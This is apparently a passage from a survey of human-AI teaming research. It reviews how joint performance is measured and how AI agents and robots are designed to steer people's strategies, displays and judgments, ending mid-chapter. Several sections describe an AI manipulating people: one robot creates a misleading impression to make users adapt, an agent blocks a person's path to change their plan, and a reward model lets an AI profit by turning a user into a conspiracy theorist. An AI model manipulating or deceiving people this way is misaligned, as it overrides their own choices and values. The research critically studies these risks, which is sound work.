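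People's ratings gave a different impression. After rounds in the optional kitchen, participants rated the statement "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" an average of 3.33 out of 5, significantly above the neutral midpoint. Biswas and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on ratings alone. Participants may have been giving the AI credit for things the measure leaves out, such as stepping aside or filling the other pot.

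### Rewarding exchanges during training

Biswas and colleagues then trained three of the agents with a bonus for constructive exchanges:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{teaming}}.$$

Over five million training steps, exchanges increased steadily with the bonus and hardly changed without it. The task score was about the same either way. If each exchange counts as one point, passing three onions adds 0.9 points to the 20 for a soup. A bonus that small can make one of two equally quick ways of cooking score higher, but it rarely makes up for losing a soup.

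The evidence consists of training curves, and no people played with the new agents. Rewarding an agent for exchanges could also lead it to restrict what the person can do. If the AI stands in the passage, the person has to hand onions over the counter, and each onion can count as a constructive exchange that earns the agent the bonus.

### The person alone and the AI alone

A more common measure compares the team with what each partner achieves alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish *human augmentation*, where the team does better than the person alone, from *human-AI synergy*, where it does better than either partner alone. They illustrate the difference with two tasks from one experiment, in which people saw an AI's prediction before answering.

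| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people in both tasks, but only in the bird task did people and the AI together outperform either alone. If the person and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would reach those figures. In the review task, people would have done better by accepting every AI prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong.

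A review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better partner alone by 0.23. Teams did better than the person alone by 0.46 when the person was the better partner, and worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was.

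Most of those systems predate generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find and read newer experiments, all involving generative AI, and updates its results as more appear. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers and finds the same pattern, with teams 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better partner. Teams did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although those studies may also differ in other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance alone, so over 90% can't show whether there was synergy.

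Results vary widely around these averages. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who worked with a language model scored 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of the two baselines. The "human-only" baseline already included recommendations from a conventional planning program, so it did not measure people working unaided. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* reports that adding relevant simulated collaborators sometimes lowered performance when the team had no structure for coordinating its work.

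The usual test for synergy is whether the team outscores its better player working alone. In a kitchen, this can be too easy to pass because two players can work in parallel. Suppose the person alone delivers three soups, the AI alone delivers four, and together they deliver five. The team passes, but in separate kitchens the two would have delivered seven in total. In the Forced Coordination layout, neither player can deliver anything alone, so even one soup would count as synergy.

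Short experiments may also miss what people learn about their partner. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answers as they went along. Without this feedback, it is hard to learn when to trust the AI. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, teams scored 0.31 below the better partner. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, though the margin of error includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so something else may explain the difference.

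### Skill at working with an AI

A joint score also depends on how well the person works with an AI, which isn't the same as how well they do the task alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separated the two with data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People worked first alone, then in conversation with one of two older models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Their statistical model gives each question a difficulty and each person two abilities, $\theta$ for working alone and $\kappa$ for working with the AI.

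The two abilities correlated at 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone, which made their solo ability easier to estimate. Solo ability affected the chance of a right answer about half as much when people had the AI's help. An increase in $\theta$ that would raise someone's chance from 50% to 73% alone would raise it only from 50% to 61% with the AI.

People alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 points and working with Llama by about 16, so each team did better than either of its members alone. The gap between the two models was 32 points when they worked alone, but only about six when each worked with a person. Ranking AI systems by their solo scores can therefore be a poor guide to how much they help people.

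People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with a dataset in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice but couldn't reply to it. In that dataset, teams did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The ability to question the AI may explain the difference, though the tasks differed too. A current model that answers nearly every question correctly would leave a person much less to add.

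Riedl and Weidmann also looked for theory of mind in the people, using language models to rate each person's messages for signs that they were considering what the AI knew or could do. People with higher ratings tended to perform better when working with the AI, but the ratings had no clear link with performance alone. The AI's replies also tended to be better when a person's rating was higher than usual for them.

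The difference between the two conditions was barely statistically significant on the main rating scale and stronger on a narrower one. The models' ratings agreed moderately with the pooled judgment of human raters, who agreed little with each other. Riedl and Weidmann also point out that a clear prompt may get a better reply whether or not its author was thinking about what the AI knows. Still, the study suggests that researchers comparing AI partners should assign people to them at random or have everyone play with all of them. Otherwise, an AI may look better because it happened to get better collaborators.

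### Who contributed the goals

All these comparisons depend on a goal that is fixed before the work starts. But people often work out what they want while they are writing or planning. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a system that records who shaped the goal. It divides a goal, such as a plan for a day in Manhattan, into requirements that someone could check separately, such as a rest stop after lunch. A language model then links each requirement to the messages that introduced it or led up to it.

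In 638 real conversations with chatbots, the AI accounted for 11% to 26% of goal-shaping, depending on the type of task. It introduced a larger share of the individual requirements, between 33% and 47% in writing, data analysis and planning. CoTrace also counts indirect influence, such as when a person asks for a rest stop only after seeing the AI's draft itinerary, which may have prompted the request.

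In simulated sessions, Kim and colleagues found that AI agents contributed more of the requirements when they had to send a message before using a tool. Their share was 42.9%, compared with 24.5% for agents that could act without saying anything. The number of requirements in a session barely correlated with the quality of the result, so a quality score is a poor measure of how much the partners added to the original goal.

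People may not notice these contributions. Ten participants planned trips with a language model and then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversations. Their ratings of how much of the work they had carried out themselves fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The participants saw CoTrace's scores before they revised their ratings, so some of the change may have come from anchoring.

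CoTrace can show that a person's request came after a suggestion from the AI. Telling whether the suggestion changed what the person wanted would also require knowing what they would have asked for without it.

### The same score, with and without a changed plan

The star and triangle game, in which two players score by reaching the same shape, illustrates this problem. Two hypothetical teams each play 100 games. In team A, the person chooses a shape and the AI follows. In team B, the AI chooses a shape at random and the person follows, even if they had the other shape in mind.

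| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 100 | 100 |
| Games that end at the star | 50 | 50 |
| Average number of moves | 8 | 8 |
| Games in which the person gave up their own plan | 0 | About 50 |

The two teams have the same outcomes, so any score calculated from outcomes alone is the same for both, even if it gives more weight to speed or to one of the shapes. The last row depends on what the person intended before the AI moved, which can't be determined from the result of a game.

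A full record of the moves helps reveal a change of mind if the person sets off toward the star and then turns around. It doesn't help if they wait for the AI's first step and change their mind before committing to a direction. Researchers could ask people to name their intended shape before each game, but they may then be more inclined to stick to it.

Researchers could also hide the AI from the person in some randomly chosen games. Team A would still win, because its AI follows the person. Team B would win only about half of those games, because the person relies on seeing the AI to know where to go. Team B's drop in score would show that the AI's visible moves had been influencing the person.

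Even this experiment can't show whether an AI is steering. The AI in team B influences the person without steering them, because it picks its shape at random and takes no account of them. Another AI might head for the star because it learned in training that people follow. Its team could match team B's scores both when the AI is hidden and when it is visible. To tell the two AIs apart, an evaluator has to know how they choose their moves.

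### What an evaluation should record

Evaluations rarely follow a team long enough to see who adapts to whom. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 23 had single-shot designs in which neither side adapted, and only 11 observed more than one episode. Moghaddam and Alipour recommend repeating episodes with the same partners, comparing the team with the better partner alone in each episode, and tracking how much people rely on the AI over time. Results from separate episodes would show, for example, whether a team improved because the AI learned the person's habits or because the person learned to work around the AI.

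It also helps to record who takes the lead, separately from whether the team succeeds. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) does this in small mazes where either the AI or the person can move to a shared target. The AI first decides whether to move itself, guide the person or leave the decision to them. The study varies whose route is shorter. Its score is the rate at which the AI moves itself when its route is at least as short as the person's, minus the rate when the person's route is shorter. An AI that moves itself 90% of the time in both cases scores 0, while one that does so 90% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second scores 0.7. Four of the paper's authors played the human side in all 480 episodes, so the paper is more useful for its method than for predicting how other people would fare.

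The table lists what an evaluation would need to record to separate the explanations that a joint score leaves open.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Did the partners need each other? | Scores for the person alone, the AI alone and each with a partner who does nothing |
| Did they use each other's work? | Exchanges offered, accepted and completed, and whether the giver meant them as offers |
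| Did the AI save the person effort? | The person's actions and waiting time, with and without the AI |
| Did the person feel that the AI adapted? | Ratings after each episode, alongside the AI's actual behaviour |
| Whose goal did they pursue? | The person's goal and plan before, during and after the task, and what prompted each change |
| Did the AI change what the person did? | Results from randomly chosen episodes in which the person can't see the AI's moves or suggestions |
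| Did the AI count on that change? | The partners it trained with, its predictions of the person's reactions and the plans it rejected |

Several of these records can mislead when taken alone. A cook who waits 20 steps for a soup may have nothing better to do, so waiting time doesn't always mean poor teamwork. Laidlaw and colleagues counted the actions an assistant saved in Minecraft. That count shows whether the assistant reduced the person's work, but not whether the person would have chosen to do it the same way. Zhang and colleagues asked participants after each game whether the agent had adapted to them and whether it had often got in their way. Someone who had unknowingly adapted to the agent could give it good ratings on both.

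The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in. A program that plans by searching through possible moves can save the plans it rejected and its predictions of how the person would react. An agent trained by trial and error may have learned to rely on people's reactions without explicitly predicting them. For such an agent, evaluators would need to compare a version trained with partners who react to the AI with one trained with partners who don't, as Yu and colleagues did with Belief-AI and Behavior-AI.

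## Changing how the person acts to improve the joint result

Belief-AI came to rely on people's reactions because its training partner watched what it did. Other researchers set out to change what people do in order to improve the team's result. They argue that people often settle on a poor strategy, and that a partner who only follows them keeps them using it. Whether such influence works is a separate question from whether it is legitimate.

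*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) gives the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The robot's sensor points forward, so the robot sees the door clearly only when walking towards it face-first. Someone who doesn't know this may turn the table the other way. If the robot learns and follows this preference, it will do the job badly every time. A robot that always insists on facing the door will get its way, but the person may stop trusting or using it. Nikolaidis and his co-authors therefore wanted a robot that pushes for the better strategy with people who are willing to change and gives way to people who aren't.

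### Estimating who will switch

In the model, each strategy is a *mode*, here turning the table clockwise or counterclockwise. If the person and the robot push in different directions, the table doesn't move. The person's *adaptability*, $\alpha$, is the probability that they then switch to the robot's mode rather than keep their own.

The robot doesn't know $\alpha$, so it gives a probability to each of five values from 0 to 1 and updates these with Bayes' rule. If all five are equally likely at first, the robot estimates a 50% chance that the person will switch. This estimate falls to 25% after one refusal and 17% after two. The robot chooses its moves by solving a version of the POMDP described earlier, with $\alpha$ as the hidden part of the state.

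A simplified case shows when the robot gives way. Suppose the better strategy earns 20 points, the worse one earns 15, and each step of delay reduces the reward by 10%. Giving way now is worth 15. If the robot insists for one more step and then gives way if it has to, it expects

$$0.9\,\big(20p + 15(1-p)\big) = 13.5 + 4.5p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the person switches. This is more than 15 when $p$ is above one third, so the robot should insist at the start and give way after one refusal. If the worse strategy earned only 5 points, the robot would hold out until the seventh refusal. How stubborn it is thus depends on how much worse its designers think the person's strategy is.

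The model also assumes that people react only to the last few steps. In a pilot with 30 people, the robot assumed that people remembered one step, and in 23% of cases the two partners kept swapping directions. When the person went back to their own first choice, the robot took this as a sign that they were giving in. A memory of three steps described people better.

In the main experiment, 69 people worked online with videos of the robot. When the robot estimated their adaptability, 57% ended up turning the table the robot's way, compared with 26% when it learned their preference by swapping roles with them. People found the robot that estimated their adaptability more trustworthy than one that never gave way, and about as trustworthy as the one that learned their preference.

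The researchers decided which strategy was better, and participants didn't carry a real table. To make the worse strategy attractive, the researchers told participants that the table was already turned slightly in that strategy's direction. They also excluded anyone who preferred the robot's strategy from the start. The experiment therefore shows that the robot could move people away from their first choice, but not that this made the team better at carrying tables. Participants saw a message when the robot was pushing the other way, but it didn't explain why or mention that the robot was estimating how readily they would switch.

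In a follow-up study of 43 people who repeated the task, those who trusted the robot more at the start and were less confident in their own ability were more likely to switch. The method may therefore affect people who doubt themselves most, whether or not their strategy is the worst. People who held out trusted the robot more after it gave way, but only 13% of them switched in the second half. In another follow-up study, 58 people carried the table and then met the robot in a hallway, where both had to pick a side. Of those who had held out with the table, 79% held out again, and several said they had learned that the robot would give way.

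### A price on disagreement

The table-carrying robot has a practical reason to give way, because the table won't move until both partners agree, but a robot arm steered by joystick doesn't, because only its own motors move it. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) point out that an arm rewarded only for the task would ignore the joystick completely. They therefore penalize the arm for every step in which the person can see it heading for a different goal from theirs.

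In the experiment, reaching the better goal earned 11 points, reaching the other earned 10, and each step of open disagreement lost up to 0.32 points. Ignoring the discount for delay, three steps at the maximum penalty nearly cancel the better goal's one-point advantage, and a fourth outweighs it. If the designers halved the penalty, the arm could resist for about twice as long before losing that advantage.

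The 51 participants each chose which of two bottles the arm should pick up first, and the researchers then defined the *other* bottle as the better goal. This simulated situations where, say, one bottle is too heavy, but the participants had no way to discover such a reason. Those who worked with an adapting robot were, however, warned that it had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs.

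In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, 9 of 16 people went along with the robot arm's choice of bottle in the last of three trials. When the arm followed the person's preference instead, only 2 of 17 changed bottles at any point. Trust didn't differ significantly between these two groups, and people trusted the persuasive arm more than one that ignored them. But with so few people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

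### Telling the person what to do

A robot can also tell a person what to do. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) returned to the table-carrying task and added a second hidden quantity, the probability that a person follows a spoken command. The robot estimates this alongside $\alpha$ and decides when speaking is worth the time step it uses. They tested three versions with 151 people and a fourth in a follow-up.

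| What the robot could do | Share of people who switched |
|---|---|
| Push the table without speaking | 60% |
| Also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Also say "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
| Also give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The 100% includes people who switched before the robot gave any command. Commands worked significantly better than silence and left trust at about the same level. The milder claim to know the best way did not work significantly better than silence, and some people didn't believe it. One said the robot "thinks that he knows better than me". Participants could not check the claim, whereas a command at least made the request clear.

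A command is an open attempt to influence someone, so in this study being open made the influence more effective. But the researchers had again decided which answer was right, and everyone followed the robot, so the study can't show whether people would have refused a bad command.

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) describes a less open method. The robot has access to its own objective and the person's, while the person knows only their own and takes the robot's behaviour at face value. In the user study, the robot's actions convinced people that it did not share their objective, so they adapted and became more involved in the task. They rated their own adaptation at 5.1 on average, compared with 3.75 for a robot that didn't assume people trusted it this way. People noticed they were adapting, but they were reacting to an impression the robot had created.

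### Influence that nobody demonstrated

All these robots start with a list of strategies and a rule for how people switch between them. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find its own ways of influencing people. In their example, a person starts chopping tomatoes for a salad because they are close by, even though the robot could make the salad and is worse than the person at plating the main course. To get the person to plate instead, the robot might put a plate next to them or stand in front of the tomatoes.

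*Offline reinforcement learning* learns from a fixed set of recorded games, without a simulator or any practice with people. It estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing well from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. An action's value thus depends on the state it leads to, and the evidence about that state can come from a different recording.

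Suppose one player picks up a plate by mistake and leaves it on the counter beside their partner, and the team earns nothing more. In nine other recordings, the partner picks up a plate beside them and serves the soup, and the team earns 40 points. The average over all ten is 36. Hong and colleagues' algorithm therefore gives leaving a plate beside the partner a value of almost 36, although the only player who did it earned nothing. They call this recombination "stitching". A clone would leave plates there only as often as people do. The algorithm also lowers its estimates for actions that the recordings don't contain, because it has no evidence to correct them.

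With stitching, a coincidence can look like influence. If the partners in the nine recordings were already on their way to serve the soup, the plate beside them didn't cause them to do it. Leaving a plate beside a person with other plans would then earn much less than 36 points.

Hong and colleagues recorded 20 ordinary Overcooked games between people. They added five in which one player earned a small reward for moving ingredients to the counters, without the other player knowing. These five games ensured that the recordings contained plenty of objects left on counters, even though nobody was trying to influence anyone.

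Hong and colleagues then tested the agent under new scoring rules. In one kitchen a soup counted double if the person delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. With ten human partners, the agent scored higher than three others: one trained to imitate all the players, one trained to imitate the ten best games, and one trained by Fictitious Co-Play. In one game it left a plate beside its partner, who put down an onion and served the soup. This sequence appeared nowhere in the recordings. Hong and colleagues also report that teams scored more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because every game starts with empty pots, so scores would rise anyway.

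#### Changing the plan behind the moves

Standing in front of the onions can stop a person from fetching one. To change what they fetch afterwards, the agent needs some idea of their *latent strategy*, the hidden plan that produces their moves. Hong and colleagues write it as $z$ and let the next plan depend on what the agent does:

$$z' \sim P(z' \mid s, a, z).$$

A neural network learns to represent these plans without labels. It compresses the last four states into eight numbers, $z$, that help predict the partner's next action. The agent then uses $z$ in its value estimates, $Q(s,a,z)$. If $z$ suggests that the person is going for onions, blocking the way has a high value. Once $z$ suggests tomatoes, the agent does better to go back to cooking.

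The same ten people played with this agent in two more open kitchens, where tomato-only soups again counted double. It scored higher than an agent that saw the same history but had no separate estimate of the person's plan, and much higher than one that saw only the current state. All the agents scored about the same with a scripted partner who always fetched onions. The agent's advantage with people therefore came from changing what they did, not from better cooking. The scores don't show whether people came to prefer tomatoes or only expected the agent to get in their way again.

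Hong and colleagues chose the bonus rules that defined good play. In the games they recorded for this second experiment, the player in the agent's role knew about the tomato bonus, while their partner knew only that some information was missing. They don't say what they told the ten people in the tests. If these players hadn't heard about the bonus, telling them about it in one sentence would probably have worked better than blocking the onions. The researchers warn that an agent with the wrong objective would coach people into doing worse, and they want future agents to represent uncertainty about what people value.

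Influence of this kind can also wear off. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that existing methods changed people's behaviour in the first few interactions, but people then learned to avoid or ignore the robot. A driver who slows down the first few times an autonomous car cuts in may later speed up to block it. Their method treats how people adapt as another hidden quantity to estimate. In one study with 11 people and a drone, and another with 20 people in a driving simulator, it kept its influence better than earlier methods over more than 25 interactions.

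Sagheb and colleagues count a change in someone's strategy as influence only if it raises the *robot's* long-term reward. The person may share this reward, but it may also conflict with what the person wants, as when both drivers want to go first.

### When the best advice makes things worse

An AI that only makes suggestions leaves every decision to the person, but it can still do harm by recommending the best action. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show this with a task of two choices. The first is between a safe route worth 0.5 points and a risky one. On the risky route, a second choice either earns 1 point or loses 1. A person acting alone takes the safe route, but would choose at random on the risky one.

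The best plan is to take the risky route and then choose correctly. Suppose the AI suggests both steps and the person accepts each suggestion with probability $\alpha$, which now means acceptance rather than adaptability. They take the safe route with probability $1-\alpha$. On the risky route, they accept the second suggestion with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise average zero. Their expected score is

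$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \alpha^2,$$

which is below 0.5 whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and one half. At $\alpha = 0.25$ it is about 0.44. The AI has talked the person into a situation that they can handle only if they keep listening. With this person, it should recommend the safe route.

The AI therefore has to model both acceptance and *fallback*, meaning what the person does after rejecting a suggestion. With $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ for the suggestions and $\pi_{\text{person}}$ for the fallback, the person's actual behaviour is the mixture

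$$\pi(a \mid s) = \alpha\,\pi_{\text{AI}}(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{person}}(a \mid s).$$

Dieckow and Murena build this mixture into the task and solve for the best suggestions. They prove that if the model of the person is correct, the person never does worse on average than they would alone. When $\alpha$ is constant, this holds because the AI could always suggest what the person would have done alone.

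With a new user, the assistant has to estimate during the interaction how likely the person is to accept advice and what they do otherwise (their fallback). A person who takes the suggested action may have accepted the advice or may have wanted to do that all along. If the acceptance probability is $\alpha = 0.5$ and the fallback picks the suggested action half the time, the person's action matches the suggestion with probability 0.75, and two thirds of those matches come from acceptance.

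In simulated grid worlds, this assistant did significantly better than one that always suggested the best action when $\alpha$ was 0.3 or less. It did worst when it greatly overestimated how often the user would listen. In a version where users became less willing to listen over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for critical moments. All the users were simulated. They were drawn to some landmarks and avoided others, and these preferences affected the assistant's advice but not the score, which rewarded reaching a target quickly. A real user might also assume that the AI suggests the action it considers best, when it actually chooses what is best to say to someone who may not listen.

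The pattern of acceptance matters as well as the rate. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows that the optimal plan is still the best advice if a person follows either all of it or none of it. In the two-choice example, a person who follows the whole plan 25% of the time averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63 points. This is more than they would average alone, even though their overall rate of acceptance is the same as before.

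#### Proposals that people can check

People also turn down good advice because they can't tell that it is good. A large rewrite of a program may be an improvement and still take too long to inspect. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the probability of acceptance as

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big),$$

where $\Delta V$ is how much better the proposal is by the user's own standards and $d$ is how far it departs from the current version. The function $g$ turns this distance into an effort of checking, $\rho$ sets how much that effort puts the user off, and $\kappa$ sets how decisively they respond. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

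In one illustration, a proposal at distance $d$ improves the result by $d$ but has a checking penalty of $0.5d^2$, with $\kappa = 1$. The user accepts a proposal at distance 1 about 62% of the time, at distance 2 half the time, and at distance 3 only 18% of the time. The expected gains are 0.62, 1.0 and 0.55, so an assistant that can make only one proposal should choose distance 2.

With more chances, the assistant may do better by proposing something the user will probably reject. In the same illustration, the user's response to a change of size 3 reveals the most about $\rho$. Like a robot that leads someone to a critical decision point, the assistant can give up some immediate progress to learn how to help later. Here, unlike in the table and bottle experiments, the user's own values define "better". However, Zhu and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users.

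#### Removing options

Advice can also work by limiting the person's options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) built a system in which an AI agent selects a subset of the possible actions, from which the person picks one. A learning algorithm adjusts how much choice the person has. In a wildfire-fighting game with 1,600 participants, people using the system did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI agent alone.

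This evidence is much stronger than that from the simulations, and it meets the test for synergy between people and AI. The game's score defined success. The system influences people by asking them to choose from its subset, a restriction built into the task, rather than through a hidden change in the robot's behaviour.

### Choosing how to show the AI's answer

The same AI prediction can lead people to different answers depending on how it is displayed. A doctor may rely more on a diagnosis shown with a high confidence score and recheck one shown with a warning. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the display as something to optimise.

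For each case, their system makes three choices. It decides whether to consult a person ($r = 1$) or use the AI's prediction directly ($r = 0$). If it consults someone, it decides what to show them and how to combine their answer with the AI's. With $y$ for the truth, $g$ for the combining rule, $l$ for the error and $c$ for the cost of the person's time, the total loss is

$$(1-r)\,l(y_{\text{AI}}, y) + r\,\big[\,l(g(y_{\text{AI}}, y_{\text{person}}), y) + c\,\big].$$

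The display doesn't appear in the formula, but it changes the probabilities of $y_{\text{person}}$.

The system learns from past records to predict the outcome of each option. Gao and colleagues prove that if its predicted losses are close enough to the real ones on average, the policy it chooses will be nearly as good as the best policy in a set specified beforehand. The guarantee holds for a range of costs and error measures without retraining. It requires that the records cover every option and that people keep responding to each display as they did in those records.

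The gap that "nearly" allows is about twice the prediction error, since the system may overrate its own choice and underrate the best alternative. One experiment allowed an error of 0.05, which permits a gap of about 0.1. The gains in all three experiments were smaller than that, so the results are better evidence of the method's usefulness than the guarantee is.

The first experiment used simulated people, based on a model fitted to real responses to AI advice. The table shows accuracy when there is no penalty for consulting the person. The figures in brackets are the share of cases in which the system consulted them.

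| Method | Art task | Sarcasm task |
|---|---|---|
| Always show the original advice | 76.8% (100%) | 72.2% (100%) |
| Always show an optimised confidence score | 77.6% (100%) | 73.3% (100%) |
| Best single policy for all cases | 77.7% (0%) | 79.2% (23%) |
| Gao and colleagues' neural network | 77.7% (4%) | 80.6% (10%) |

Optimising the display alone added only about one percentage point. On the sarcasm task, most of the improvement came from consulting people less often.

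The second experiment used real assessments of chest X-rays by 159 radiologists. The system chose among the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. With no penalty for consultation, it raised the diagnostic score by about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 over using the best single option for every X-ray. The third experiment, on house prices, again simulated people's revised estimates. The average error fell from 13.4% to 10.5%, but the system asked for a revision in fewer than 3% of cases, so changes in people's judgments can explain little of the gain.

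In all three experiments, "better" meant closeness to the known answer minus a penalty for people's time, which the system's operator sets. Nobody worked with the finished system, so the results don't show how people would react if they learned that it chooses displays to influence them. An optimised confidence score may differ from the AI's real confidence. Gao and colleagues warn that their method could manipulate people's judgment, and they call for transparency and auditing. But a radiologist who knows that the program adjusted the score to get a certain reaction may start to discount it, and the old records would then no longer predict that radiologist's decisions.

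## Whether adapting to a person can be separated from steering them

An AI can steer people even if nobody designed it to. If it predicts how someone will react to each of its possible actions and picks the action with the best expected result, it will pick some actions because of the reactions they cause.

Let $b$ be what the person does, $V(a,b)$ the score when the AI takes action $a$ and the person does $b$, and $a_0$ a default action such as standing still. The expected score of $a$ then splits into two parts:

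$$\sum_b P(b \mid a)\,V(a,b) = \underbrace{\sum_b P(b \mid a_0)\,V(a,b)}_{\text{person's behaviour held fixed}} + \underbrace{\sum_b \big[P(b \mid a) - P(b \mid a_0)\big]V(a,b)}_{\text{gain from changing it}}$$

In the fire example, the hydrant plan takes 12 steps if the person's behaviour stays fixed. The possible change in their behaviour saves $6q$ steps on average, where $q$ is the probability that they switch tools, so the plan can beat the 10-step walk only because of that change.

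An AI that adapted without steering would rank its actions by the first part alone. An ordinary planner or learning algorithm ranks them by the sum of the parts, and the score doesn't show how much each part contributed.

Adapting to a person is fairly easy to separate from steering them here because everyone wants the fire out from start to finish. The separation is much harder to make when the AI's actions can also change what the person counts as a good result.

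### A person whose judgments change

Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 work on influenceable reward functions, model this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. The reward $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ depends on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how they judge the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. In an assistance game, $\theta$ stays fixed and the AI has to discover it. Here $\theta$ can change from step to step, and the AI's actions can affect how:

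$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

As before, influence means a departure from the course that $\theta$ would have taken if the AI had done nothing.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown one at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI stops, he returns to his natural state.

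Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over $H$ steps, leaving him alone earns $10H$ points. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$, because he rates the first step very badly but is changed into someone who rates the later ones highly. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 points to 0), but influencing him scores higher over three (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100).

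The −100 may understate how much Bob minds, and the AI would leave him alone if he could make his objection grow with the length of the interaction. But then the conspiracy-theorist Bob could raise his ratings too, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the two could keep raising their numbers without end.

#### Eight objectives

An AI that optimises for a person's judgments needs a rule for choosing among them when they change over time. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find a fault in each.

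| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can favour making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in their first views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Rules out improving on that course, and can still allow unwanted influence |
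| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Often leaves only inaction |

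Bob's AI maximised *real-time reward*. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use it, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment.

*Initial reward* can still lead an AI to keep people as they are or change them, though it seems safer because the AI gains nothing from winning a later Bob's approval. The AI leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the best plan is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he drifts away. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that maximises his initial judgment encourages him to become a poet, and keeps doing so even after he regrets it.

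The last objective in the table starts from *unambiguous desirability*. A policy $\pi$ passes if every version of the person expects to do at least as well with it as with inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD then picks one where no alternative is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. This allows influence, but only if every version welcomes it. Natural Bob rejects the conspiracy theories, so the AI does nothing. It would also do nothing for someone who doesn't want a push now but would be grateful for it later.

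Shortening the AI's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that looked only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone, but it might serve clickbait, which brings an immediate reward but loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon lets the AI take that loss into account, but also gives it time for slower kinds of influence.

#### What this implies for Belief-AI

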